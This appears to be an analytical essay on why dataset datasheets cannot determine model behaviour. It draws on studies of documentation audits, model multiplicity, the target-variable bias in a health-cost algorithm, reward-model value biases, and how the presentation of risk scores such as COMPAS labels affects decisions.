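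This is discouraging for the view that writing a datasheet makes creators reflect. Two of the researchers, Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, had co-written the datasheets proposal, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad. But the study was not a fair test of datasheets, and Heger and colleagues say that nobody should read it as an evaluation of them. Participants received all the questions at once in a 15-page Word document, after their datasets already existed, whereas the proposal recommends adapting the questions and answering them while creating the dataset. The study also had no comparison group. A few participants did say that the exercise had made them think, and one said it had made them think about several other datasets too.

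### Why creators leave gaps

Participants often complained about lack of time, though filling out a datasheet took very little time compared with making a dataset. Most needed between thirty minutes and three hours. The one who wrote detailed answers took five or six hours, but spent only one or two of them on the questions themselves. They spent the rest noting, for the study, where the company already kept the information. The bigger problem was that participants got nothing for doing the work, and one said, "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork."

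They were also unsure who would read their datasheets. Only two had plans to share their dataset outside the company, and many wrote as if for themselves, without explaining terms or tools that a stranger wouldn't know. Some doubted that colleagues would read a datasheet at all. One participant's team kept a wiki about its data, but most people glanced at it and then arranged a meeting to ask questions.

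Writing the document late makes some answers much harder to give than others. A creator can count the examples at any time, but to find out how someone obtained consent three years ago, they have to ask whoever was there, who may have left. Several participants worked with data that another team had collected, and they often couldn't answer the questions on collection. Only one asked anybody for help. This difficulty probably explains much of what the audits found, since the answers most often missing are those that nobody can recover from the data.

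Datasets that keep changing cause a different problem. Heger and colleagues asked participants to choose datasets that rarely change, but ten of the 14 chose ones that grew continuously, probably because they worked with those every day. In response to the question about the collection period, one participant pointed out that collection had begun when the company was founded and had never stopped. Others worried that a datasheet would soon be out of date. A data scientist said they wouldn't have much confidence in one written two years earlier.

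Legal exposure could also discourage creators. A creator who answers "no" to the question about consent makes a written admission that a claimant's lawyers might use. The evidence for this is thin, and one engineer in the interviews expected the opposite. The engineer hoped datasheets would make colleagues less afraid of a disciplinary committee, because they could show that they had checked what they were allowed to do with the data. Both effects are plausible. An internal datasheet mostly protects the people who use the data, but publishing it also gives outsiders something to complain about.

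### Shorter forms, standard formats and requirements

An obvious remedy is to ask developers for less documentation. Google published a "data card" with Open Images, its collection of labelled pictures. Gebru and colleagues describe the card as a lightweight version of a datasheet. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson set out a fuller proposal for Data Cards in 2022. A shorter document is quicker to write and more likely to be read, but it leaves out detail that some readers will need.

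Audits of the Hugging Face template, which is also fairly short at 17 subsections, suggest that length is not the main obstacle. Creators describe the contents of their data but often skip its biases and limitations. When they do write about these, they write about 98 words on average, according to Yang and colleagues. The same paper cites a Hugging Face user study in which people found limitations the hardest part to write, and removing other questions from the form would not make that part easier.

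Croissant is a standard machine-readable format for describing datasets. Version 1.1 has ten basic fields, such as licence and language, and twenty on responsible AI, such as collection, annotation and limitations. Arda and colleagues report that Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML all support it. If creators fill in the fields, a developer can search thousands of datasets at once, for example to find every Swahili dataset with a licence that allows commercial use. Some of the practitioners in the interviews had asked for this kind of search.

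A standard field is only useful if people agree on what belongs in it. When several people checked the "publisher" field for the same papers, they agreed slightly less often than chance would predict, because some took the publisher to be the website hosting the data, others the conference, and others the authors' university. Platforms can work out technical details from the files automatically, but someone has to write a few sentences for the fields on responsible AI. In the papers that people had checked, 35.6% of the responsible AI fields had no answer, compared with 11.9% of the basic fields.

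A repository's design does affect what its dataset pages include, though. Rondina and colleagues found links to work that had used the dataset on 92% of the Hugging Face pages and all of the UC Irvine pages, but on none at Kaggle or OpenML. Hugging Face and UC Irvine had a place for such links in their standard layout. Providing a place is an easy way to get simple facts, but it has worked less well for difficult questions such as a dataset's limitations, which Hugging Face's layout also has a place for.

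Requirements address the lack of reward more directly. In 2026, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required all dataset submissions to include a Croissant file with the responsible-AI fields. Researchers care a great deal about publishing there, so creators now have a reason to document their datasets, and they have to do it while they still remember how they made them. However, in surveys after the 2025 conference, 16% of authors in the datasets track reported difficulties with submission, mainly with hosting their data and producing the Croissant file.

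A conference can't require documentation for datasets that companies never submit, and it can't easily make people write good answers. One practitioner whom Heger and colleagues interviewed expected to get by with "filling minimal amount of information and still be okay". Reviewers could prevent this by reading the files and sending back the poor ones, but that would add to their work too.

### Can a language model write the datasheet?

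Hugging Face now has more than 500,000 public datasets, and users added over 32,000 a month in 2025. Nobody is going to document all of these by hand. Many of the practitioners in the interviews wanted software to do as much of the writing as possible, although Gebru and colleagues object that this would let dataset creators skip the reflection that datasheets are meant to encourage.

Language models are already quite good at extracting answers from a paper. For their benchmark, Arda and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill in all 30 Croissant fields for each paper. People checked the entries for 102 papers and judged the entry fully correct in 83.4% of ratings. The most common fault was an incomplete answer, followed by a correct fact in the wrong field. Invented answers made up 9.7% of the faults, or less than 2% of all ratings. The checkers saw the model's answer before they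 looked for their own, which may have made them somewhat lenient.

Arda and colleagues then compared other models and methods on 88 of the papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 0.709 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scoring required a close match for short fields and gave half credit for partly correct long ones, so the score is not a percentage of correct answers. Systems that split the work into several steps did worse than the same model reading the whole paper once. They missed 10.9% to 14.8% of the responsible-AI answers that were in the papers, compared with 2.4% for the single reading. Information about annotation or possible harms is often scattered across a paper, and a system that breaks up the task can miss some of it.

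Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes, but they can only extract what somebody has written down, and scores fell steadily as papers contained less information. If a paper doesn't mention what the annotators earned, the model should leave the field blank, so the datasheet still has that gap. Guessing would do more harm than leaving a blank, because readers can't easily spot a plausible invention.

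The objection about reflection is harder to assess. It applies only if people think about their answers when they write a datasheet by hand, and most of the practitioners in the interviews wrote brief answers without considering the possible harms. An automatic draft would have given them a fuller document with little loss of reflection. A careful team that starts early would lose more, because finding a question they can't answer well might lead its members to change how they collect the data. A model that drafts the datasheet from the finished paper can't prompt that change, because the data has already been collected.

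It therefore makes sense to automate only some answers. Software can count examples, list file formats and copy facts from a paper, tasks that creators find tedious and learn little from. The creators should answer the questions about reasons, consent and unsuitable uses, and could start with the fields that the model left blank. They would also have to check the rest of the draft, and a tired reader may approve a fluent paragraph without much thought. A trial could measure this risk by having some creators write from scratch and others correct a draft, then comparing how many problems each group finds in its own dataset.

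## Why can one datasheet stand behind very different models?

Even if a datasheet is complete and honest, a reader can't tell from it what a model trained on the data will do. The dataset's creators usually write the datasheet before the model exists, and other people usually build the model, so the creators can't document the decisions those people will make.

Thousands of developers may train models on one popular dataset, and a single developer may combine a dozen datasets in one model. Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document*, a guide to documenting machine learning, recommends attaching a separate datasheet to every dataset that goes into a model. A model made from a dozen datasets would then come with a dozen datasheets. If the developer had drawn half of the training examples from one dataset, none of the datasheets would record that.

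The same is true of electronic components, as Gebru and colleagues recognised. A capacitor's datasheet describes how the capacitor behaves, but not whether a radio built with it will work.

The questions on uses do cover future uses of the dataset, and a good answer can prevent a bad model. If the creators of a collection of skin photographs warn that nearly all of them show pale skin, a developer may look for photographs of darker skin. Creators can also link to a list of papers and systems that use the dataset, which can stay current if somebody maintains it. But the link only leads to other people's documents, and the other answers on uses are advice, so the datasheet can't record whether anyone followed them.

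### From the same records to different models

Suppose a hospital wants to find patients with high medical need so that it can offer them extra care. It has several years of patient records and an excellent datasheet for them, but its developers still have a lot to decide.

Developers using the patient records must choose a target variable, because the records have no column for "need". They could predict next year's spending, next year's emergency visits, or the number of chronic conditions that will flare up. They must also choose a type of model. A simple scoring sheet adds up points for each risk factor, and a doctor can check it by hand. A large collection of decision trees can pick up combinations, such as a drug that is dangerous only for people with kidney disease, but it is too complex for anyone to work through by hand.

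Then they choose a loss function, the formula that turns each error into a penalty. Training minimizes the total penalty. Suppose the developers are predicting spending, and five patients with identical records go on to cost $1,000, $1,000, $2,000, $3,000 and $43,000. If the penalty is the square of the error, the best prediction for such a patient is the mean, $10,000, but if the penalty is the size of the error, the best prediction is the median, $2,000.

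The developers can also give some examples more weight. If ℓᵢ is the penalty for patient *i* and *w*ᵢ is that patient's weight, training minimises *w*₁ℓ₁ + *w*₂ℓ₂ + … + *w*ₙℓₙ. Often every weight is 1. A hospital that considers overlooking a high-need patient five times as bad as bothering a healthy one could give each high-need patient a weight of 5.

Developers then tune the model by trying different values for the settings that training doesn't adjust, such as the number of trees, and comparing the results on data they have held back. Two runs with the same settings can still produce different models, because many kinds of training start from random numbers. Partnership on AI asks developers to record where these random "seeds" come from and where they have saved them. The developers keep one of the candidate models and set a threshold for offering care.

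They also have to decide what counts as a good test result, which can reverse the ranking of two models. Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to help judge whether an inmate is likely to return to prison. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) tested it on 1,881 releases from 2019, 29% of which were followed by a return to prison within five years. RisCanvi was right in 71.5% of cases, while CatBoost, a newer type of model, was right in only 63.6%.

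However, RisCanvi got its score largely by predicting that hardly anyone would return to prison. It missed 84.3% of those who did, compared with 12.1% for CatBoost. CatBoost raised more false alarms, wrongly flagging 46.6% of the people who stayed out of prison, compared with 5.2% for RisCanvi. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for people who returned and people who didn't, puts CatBoost ahead by 70.7% to 55.3%. Both models were tested on the same data, and no description of that data could determine which measure to use.

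### Equally accurate models that disagree

Developers often find that several candidates do about equally well. Model multiplicity is the existence of several models that are about equally accurate on the same data but differ in their individual predictions. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, gave a formal definition for models that answer yes or no. Let *R*(*h*) be the share of cases that a model *h* gets wrong, and let *h*₀ be the model that the developers would normally use, the one with the fewest errors. A competing model is any *h* for which

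*R*(*h*) ≤ *R*(*h*₀) + ε,

where ε is a small tolerance, such as one percentage point. Multiplicity exists if at least one competing model gives at least one person a different answer from *h*₀.

Marx and colleagues measure the disagreement between competing models in two ways. Discrepancy is the largest share of answers that could change if developers replaced *h*₀ with a single competing model. Ambiguity is the share of people whose answer would change under at least one competing model. Ambiguity is at least as large as discrepancy, and it can be larger because different models can change different people's answers.

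Accuracy limits how far the models can disagree. When there are only two possible answers, two models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate can't exceed the sum of their error rates. The best model's error rate is *R*(*h*₀) and a competitor's is at most *R*(*h*₀) + ε, so discrepancy is at most 2*R*(*h*₀) + ε. If the best model is wrong 2% of the time and ε is 1%, a competitor can change no more than 5% of the answers. If the best model is wrong 30% of the time, the limit rises to 61%, which is too loose to rule out much disagreement.

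Now suppose the hospital tests two models, A and B, on 1,000 patients. The patients fall into two groups of 500, and 50 in each group have high need.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| High-need patients missed in group one (of 50) | 10 | 20 |
| High-need patients missed in group two (of 50) | 30 | 20 |
| False alarms (of 900 patients without high need) | 60 | 60 |
| Total errors | 100 | 100 |
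| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

Models A and B each flag 120 patients, half of whom have high need, so they look the same on these totals. But A misses 20% of the high-need patients in group one and 60% of those in group two, while B misses 40% in each group. They must disagree about at least 20 patients, ten with high need in each group, and could disagree about as many as 200.

The datasheet is identical for both models. It would show two groups of equal size with equal need, which would probably reassure a reader. The difference between the models could come simply from their inputs. Perhaps A relies on the number of past appointments and B on blood tests, and people in group two find it hard to get appointments.

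The hospital can't simply pick the better model, either, because neither is better for both groups. If it chooses B because the miss rates are equal, ten more high-need patients in group one go without help and ten more in group two receive it. This is a value judgment, and a hospital that looks only at overall accuracy will make it without noticing. Overall accuracy can also hide a worse failure, since a model that flagged nobody would also be 90% accurate.

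### How much real models disagree

Marx and colleagues measured multiplicity in records of American defendants that the news organisation ProPublica gathered to investigate COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. A model 1% less accurate than the best one gave different predictions for more than 17% of the people. The choice of model affected the predictions for 44%. Marx and colleagues think these people should have a say in which model an organisation uses and be able to contest its predictions.

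Singh and Castillo found a milder case in Catalonia. They built 78 models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. Two models picked at random agreed about a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of the people, even though the models gave quite different weights to the same facts about an inmate. Most disagreements concerned people whose scores were close to the threshold.

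The two sets of results are more similar than they look. The 17% comes from the competing model whose predictions differed most from the best model's, whereas the Catalan figure implies that an average pair of models differed on 9% of people. A fairer comparison is between the 44% and the roughly 30% of people for whom the Catalan models did not all make the same prediction. Singh and Castillo also searched for models instead of examining every possible one, so they may have missed some differences. They required each model to lower an inmate's score when the inmate made progress in rehabilitation, which probably excluded some unusual models. Even at 9%, swapping one Catalan model for another would change the prediction for about 170 of the 1,881 people in the test.

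Models trained on the same data can disagree by chance alone. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained fifty models for each combination of five medical image collections and four model designs. The fifty models in each combination differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. Accuracy varied by as much as 16% within a combination, yet a statistical test could distinguish only two of the 1,000 models from the best in their group. Models that did well on the data used to compare candidates often did worse on the final test set, so the usual procedure of keeping the highest-scoring candidate was close to choosing at random.

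The effect on patients varied widely. With one design, the fifty models disagreed about only 1.2% of the blood-cell images. With another, they disagreed about 50% of the breast ultrasound images, though this figure counts an image even if only one of the fifty models differed from the rest. Greater accuracy increased agreement. A larger version of one design raised average accuracy on the ultrasound images from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share on which all fifty models agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points.

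Multiplicity therefore matters little for some problems and a lot for others. A datasheet gives a few hints about which to expect, since small datasets and unreliable labels leave more room for error, but someone has to train several models and compare them to find out.

Developers who do this must then decide how to handle the disagreements. Lockfisch and colleagues suggest letting the models vote and sending a case to a doctor when the vote is too close. Singh and Castillo prefer to give each inmate the lowest score any model produces, following the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. Their rule did well in the test, with a balanced accuracy of 70.6%, although it missed 31.1% of the people who returned to prison. In the hospital example, a high score brings extra care, so the same rule would deny that care in every doubtful case.

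### Spending in place of need

The best-known example of a harmful target variable comes from American health care. Many health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing attention and more appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

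In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used health risk-prediction tools. Outsiders normally see only such a tool's outputs, but the researchers also had its inputs and knew its target variable. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White, using a large academic hospital's records from 2013 to 2015.

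The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if they scored higher than 97% of patients. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients, and they also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes. In effect, Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same help.

The tool did not use race as an input. Its target variable was the patient's total medical spending over the coming year, which its developers used as a proxy for need, and it predicted spending well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But when Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, so a tool that predicted spending accurately was bound to underestimate their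 needs. Likely reasons for the lower spending include trouble getting to a clinic, lower trust in doctors, and discrimination by doctors.

To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure is an upper estimate of what a better tool could achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual health during the year, which no tool could know in advance.

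In another experiment, closer to a developer's real options, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same records, changing only the target variable. One predicted total spending, another predicted avoidable spending on emergencies and hospital stays, and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the total-spending model and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions model.

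Each of the three targets was defensible. The patients that the total-spending model ranked as highest-risk accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for those picked by the chronic-conditions model, so a health system mainly concerned with its budget had a reason to predict spending. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined spending with health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

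An insurer's datasheet for its claims records might have prevented this. It would have explained that the insurer collected the data to pay bills, and that each example contained a patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs. A thoughtful creator might have added, under uses, that spending understates the needs of people who have trouble getting care. Somebody could have written that warning, because researchers had known for at least two decades that less money goes to Black patients with the same needs. A developer who read it might have chosen a different target. But the audits of dataset pages found that creators rarely name unsuitable uses, and an insurer would have had little reason to think about this one.

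Without the warning, nothing in the datasheet would have looked wrong, because the cost figures were correct. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), an earlier summary of the research, attributes the bias to the algorithm's objective, not to the underlying data. The spending column did carry the bias, since it reflected unequal access to care. But the same records contained diagnoses, and the experiment with three targets showed that developers could have used them to get a very different result.

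The answer changes if the manufacturer writes a datasheet for its own training set. One of the questions on composition is whether each example has a label or target. The manufacturer would have had to answer "next year's spending", and a hospital considering the tool could have seen that "risk" meant cost. This would have helped, although the hospital still wouldn't have known how many Black patients using cost as the target would leave out.

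Finding that out requires comparing targets, which need not require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method called AEquity that could identify the least biased of three targets in this case from the records of only 1,024 patients. A manufacturer could report such a result in its datasheet if it had considered other targets.

### Would representative data have helped?

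People often respond to a biased model by asking for representative data, meaning data whose make-up matches the population the model will serve. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that representative data are neither sufficient nor necessary for an unbiased model.

Balanced or representative data isn't enough to make a model fair. Model A in the hospital example missed three times as many high-need patients in group two as in group one, although the groups were equal in size and need. The health-care tool would have had the same problem even with a perfect sample of American patients, because the gap between spending and need exists in the population too.

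Representative data aren't necessary because developers can adjust the weights during training. Suppose a dataset has 900 patients from group one and 100 from group two, but the hospital serves equal numbers of each. With equal weights, group one has nine times as much influence on the model. If developers give each patient in group two a weight of 9, they minimise

(sum of penalties in group one) + 9 × (sum of penalties in group two),

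and each group has a total weight of 900. They can do this while preparing the data, for example by including every record from group two nine times, and a datasheet for the prepared data might then mention it. They can also do it in the training code, which leaves the dataset exactly as it was. Shen and colleagues point out that no current transparency requirement covers weighting in the training algorithm.

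The Catalan models are an example, although the imbalance there was in outcomes, not groups. Singh and Castillo wanted to train on recent releases, but nobody can confirm that a person has stayed out of prison for five years until the five years are over. For 2015 to 2018, they therefore included only people who had already returned, so about 55% of people in the training data had gone back to prison, compared with 29% in the test year. Anyone reading a datasheet for this collection would have good reason to worry.

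Yet the models trained on it were more accurate than models trained without the lopsided years. Singh and Castillo trained their models with a loss that weighted the two outcomes equally. When they applied their lowest-score rule, the largest gap in false-alarm rates between groups in the test was 0.5 percentage points, compared with 7.5 points for RisCanvi.

Weighting has limits, though. If only ten of the 100 patients in group two have high need, the model still has just ten examples to learn from, and a single wrong diagnosis now counts nine times. Weights can't make up for a group that is missing altogether, so the argument that representative data aren't necessary works only if every group has some examples. Weights also don't correct a poor choice of target. Developers need the size of each group to set the weights, so a datasheet that gives those figures is useful, but it would look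 the same if developers ignored them.

### When one company makes the data and the model

With chatbots it is harder to separate the dataset from the model. After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples that show how they want it to behave. Much of this material is preference data, for which annotators see two responses to the same prompt and indicate which they prefer (*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, 2026).

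Developers can use these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that gives each response a score. In the usual version, the reward model estimates the probability that an annotator prefers response *a* to response *b* as

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))),

where *r* is the score. If *a* scores one point more than *b*, the probability is about 73%. The developers then train the chatbot to write responses with high scores, but they normally subtract a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. A number called β sets the size of the penalty. With a small β, the chatbot may change a great deal in pursuit of high scores, and with a large one it stays close to its earlier behaviour. Another method, direct preference optimisation, does without the separate reward model but still needs a β. A datasheet for the comparisons would be the same whatever method or β the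 developers used.

The choice of starting model also matters. Christian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models that anyone can download. Those built on Meta's Llama models tended to favour language about "agency", a psychologist's term for qualities such as ambition and achievement, while those built on Google's Gemma models tended to favour "communion", which covers warmth and connection with others. The difference remained even when developers had used the same preference data and fine-tuning process. It was also durable when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models, varying the source and amount of preference data.

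*RewardBench 2* (2025) found a related effect. Reward models rated text from their own base model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did, even apart from the effect of their training data. Neither result shows how much of the effect would remain in a finished chatbot, but both are direct evidence that the same preference data can produce models with different values.

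It isn't obvious whether choosing a base model is a data decision or a model decision. A developer chooses Llama or Gemma much as the hospital chose between a scoring sheet and decision trees. But Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the original language models, which had already learned from enormous collections of text. Preference data also involve both kinds of decision. The two responses that an annotator compares usually come from a language model that somebody had to select, and sometimes another language model does the annotating. When a company tells its annotators what makes a response good, it is also deciding what it wants the chatbot to do, so the labelling instructions largely determine the target variable.

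This weakens the structural reason for the gap, at least where one company commissions the comparisons and trains the model. Its staff know the starting model, the value of β and the candidates they rejected, and they could add all of these to the datasheet after training. If they leave them out, it is because the standard questions don't cover them or the company would rather keep them private.

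The reason still fully applies to preference data that developers share. Some of the reward models in *RewardBench 2* were trained on a collection called Tulu and others on one called Skywork, and the creators of such a collection can't know which base model the next user will pick. Even a single company may train several generations of chatbot on the same comparisons. If the datasheet includes the starting model and β, somebody will have to revise it for each new generation, even though the comparisons haven't changed.

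## Why does a datasheet not show how outputs are presented and used?

Two hospitals could run the same model, trained on data with the same datasheet, and still treat the same patient differently, because each decides how to turn the model's score into something a nurse can act on.

### From a score to a decision

Suppose the hospital in the earlier example has picked model B, which gives one patient a score of 0.4963. The hospital flags patients who score 0.5 or more. Its software will flag her if it rounds the score to one decimal place before checking the threshold, but not if it checks the unrounded score.

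The software may then sort patients into bands. If "medium" covers everything from 0.4 to 0.7, a patient at 0.41 looks the same as one at 0.69. It may rank them instead, and then the nurse can't tell whether the patient in 87th place is nearly as ill as the first or much healthier. If the programme has only 80 places, somebody cuts the list off there, and the 87th patient misses out but might have got in during a quieter month.

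The hospital may also attach an explanation, such as "three emergency visits this year", or the model's confidence level. A nurse who knows that two of those visits were for a broken wrist may decide to ignore the flag, which would have been harder if she had seen only a number.

The software's default setting can also affect who is enrolled. It could enrol every flagged patient unless a nurse objects within a week, which in a busy month would probably admit almost everyone on the list. Or it could enrol nobody until a nurse clicks a button, which might leave places empty. Nurses can override the software in both cases, but they will probably accept its choice more often if overriding requires a written reason and accepting takes one click.

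### "High need" or "about a 50% chance"

Model B flags 120 of the 1,000 patients, and 60 of those 120 have high need. One screen could show "high need" beside all 120 names, while another could show "about a 50% chance of high need".

"High need" reads like a finding, so a nurse with a full shift has little reason to check it, and the obvious next step is to enrol the patient. If she enrols all 120, about half the places go to people without high need. "About a 50% chance" gives her a reason to find out more first, perhaps by opening the record or ringing the patient. At fifteen minutes each, checking 120 patients takes 30 hours, so a hospital could reasonably prefer to give some places to patients without high need.

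The wording also matters for the 880 patients whom the model doesn't flag. Forty of them, or about 4.5%, have high need. If the screen lists all 880 as "low need", a nurse who is worried about one of them may conclude she is mistaken. Showing "about a 5% chance" of high need makes it easier for her to act on what she has noticed.

The percentage also hides differences between patients, because it is an average. Perhaps 34 of the 40 patients with the highest scores have high need, 18 of the next 40, and 8 of the last 40. The average is 50% (60 of 120), but the chances in the three groups are 85%, 45% and 20%. A hospital that shows 50% for every patient is still putting them into a band, labelled with a number.

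In interviews for *Clinician perspectives on the utility and acceptability of OxSATS*, a study of a tool that estimates suicide risk after self-harm, 11 clinicians (73%) preferred percentages to labels such as "high". But they also wanted guidance on what level of risk should worry them, which serves some of the same purpose as a label. Labels can also be unclear. According to *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication*, professionals may vary widely in how they interpret "high risk".

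### How COMPAS turns a score into a word

COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, produces a label in three steps, according to the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) from its maker, Northpointe. The software calculates a raw score. It then converts the score to a decile, a number from 1 to 10 that shows where the person stands in a comparison group of other offenders (the norm group). Finally, it converts the decile to a band. For the risk of reoffending, deciles 1 to 4 are "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

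In one norm group of 7,381 people, the fourth decile for general reoffending ended at a raw score of −0.4 and the seventh at 0.2. A man who scored −0.4 was therefore labelled "low", while men who scored −0.3 and 0.2 were both labelled "medium", although the first two scores differ by only 0.1 and the last two by 0.5.

The decile depends on the norm group as well as the person. The 2012 version offered eight groups, four for each sex: prison and parole, jail, probation, and a mixture. The mixed group was the default, but an agency could pick another. Northpointe warned that if a norm group consisted of very violent people, a low decile would not necessarily mean a low risk of violence.

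The label for a given decile also depends on the scale. The fifth decile is "medium" for risk of reoffending, "unlikely" for financial problems and "highly probable" for substance abuse. The top band for substance abuse covers deciles 5 to 10, or roughly six in ten people in the norm group. There may be a good clinical reason for such a wide band, but a probation officer who sees only the label might think a person in that band is unusual.

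Northpointe set the standard cut-offs and let local agencies decide how much risk to tolerate. In *Measurement & Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009), Northpointe said it called deciles 8 and above high risk because they are in the top third of the distribution. That ranking doesn't establish how likely a person must be to reoffend before a court should treat him differently. The company told agencies and communities to find their own "comfort levels" for each risk scale. In its experience, rural criminal justice systems tolerated less risk than urban ones. Two people with the same decile could therefore get different supervision because they lived in different counties.

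A datasheet for the norm group could record who was in it and where the deciles fell, but not which norm group each agency would select or how much risk each county would accept. Northpointe's manuals include the standard bands, which shows that developers can document this stage, but the manuals are instructions for staff on using the product and contain little about the alternatives.

Cut-offs are easy to publish, as the US Bureau of Prisons does in *Cut Points Used for PATTERN v. 1.3* for the tool that estimates federal prisoners' risk of reoffending. On the general scale, a man is classed as high-risk at 55 points and a woman at 53. A prisoner who knows his score can check his category against the list, but he can't learn from the numbers alone why the cut-off for men is 55 instead of 50.

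### Experiments in which only the presentation changed

The best evidence that presentation matters comes from experiments in which the model stays the same. For *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues recruited 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. They were supposed to call the police only if they thought he might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the man was African-American or Caucasian, and whether the summary indicated that he was Muslim.

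Some participants received no advice. The rest received advice from a language model, either an unbiased one or one that the researchers had deliberately trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was phrased as a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

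Without advice, participants showed no significant bias. When the biased model made recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for Caucasian men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for other men. For non-experts, the ratios were 1.55 and 1.72. An odds ratio of 1.54 would raise a 30% chance of calling the police to about 40%. When the same model only raised flags, none of these differences was significant.

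Adam and colleagues also measured how far participants followed the model's advice. The table shows the odds of calling the police when the model suggested it, divided by the odds when it didn't, so a value of 1 means the advice had no influence.

| | Recommendation, unbiased model | Recommendation, biased model | Flag, unbiased model | Flag, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
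| Non-experts | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

Flags seem to have worked mostly because participants paid less attention to them. That helped when the model was biased, but participants also made less use of the unbiased model. The evidence that flags reduced bias is weaker than the evidence that they reduced the model's influence. For clinicians, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of race was 1.06 to 2.25 with recommendations and 0.76 to 1.65 with flags, and these ranges overlap a good deal. For the influence of the biased model, the intervals don't overlap.

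*Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on AI advice, argues that even systems that only describe a situation can favour some goals over others. In the hotline experiment, for example, a flag for risk of violence drew attention to the danger the man might pose, whereas a flag for risk of suicide would have drawn attention to the danger he was in.

A 2014 experiment by Varela, Boccaccini and colleagues casts doubt on whether hospitals and courts should replace words with numbers. According to Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk*, 211 people who had reported for jury duty read about a man convicted of a sexual offence. He had scored either 1 or 6 on the Static-99R, a tool for predicting further sexual offences. Participants who were given the score of 6 read either that he was in the "High" risk category, that his rate of reoffending was 2.91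 times that of a typical sex offender, or that 31.2% of men with his score had been rearrested for a sexual offence within five years.

Participants who read "High" rated the high-scoring man as riskier than did those who read either number. They also rated him as riskier than the man with a score of 1, whose category was "Low". Those who read percentages rated the two men almost the same, although the rates were 31.2% and 9.4%. Almost 80% of participants who read that the low-scoring man's rate was about three-quarters of the typical rate still thought he was more likely to reoffend than other offenders.

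So a precise percentage can have no effect on its readers. It also depends on the choice of comparison group, which they may not notice. The 31.2% came from a group of especially high-risk men. In the group that the tool's workbook recommends for most evaluations, the rate for a score of 6 was 14.7%.

Showing a label and a rate together may be better than showing either alone. *Communicating violence risk during testimony* studied 155 former jurors and found that their predictions of future violence were highest when they saw only a label ("medium risk") or only a list of interventions the defendant needed, with no rate of reoffending.

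### When presentation made little difference

Several experiments with people who work in courts found little or no effect. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission, which was developing its own risk scale, tested six displays on 200 judges, lawyers, probation officers and other staff. In *Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania* (Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues, 2016), each participant judged six real cases before and after seeing the offender's risk score. The displays varied in how much they revealed about what went into the score, and in whether they showed rearrest rates in a graph or a table.

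Participants changed their estimate in 45% of cases, usually by a small amount. The amount of detail made no difference. The choice between graph and table mattered only for the two burglaries, where it had opposite effects and changed the average by about a third of a point or less on a ten-point scale. Participants clearly preferred full detail and the graph. Only 21% of survey recipients gave usable answers, and Ruback and colleagues acknowledge that the study may have been too small to detect some effects.

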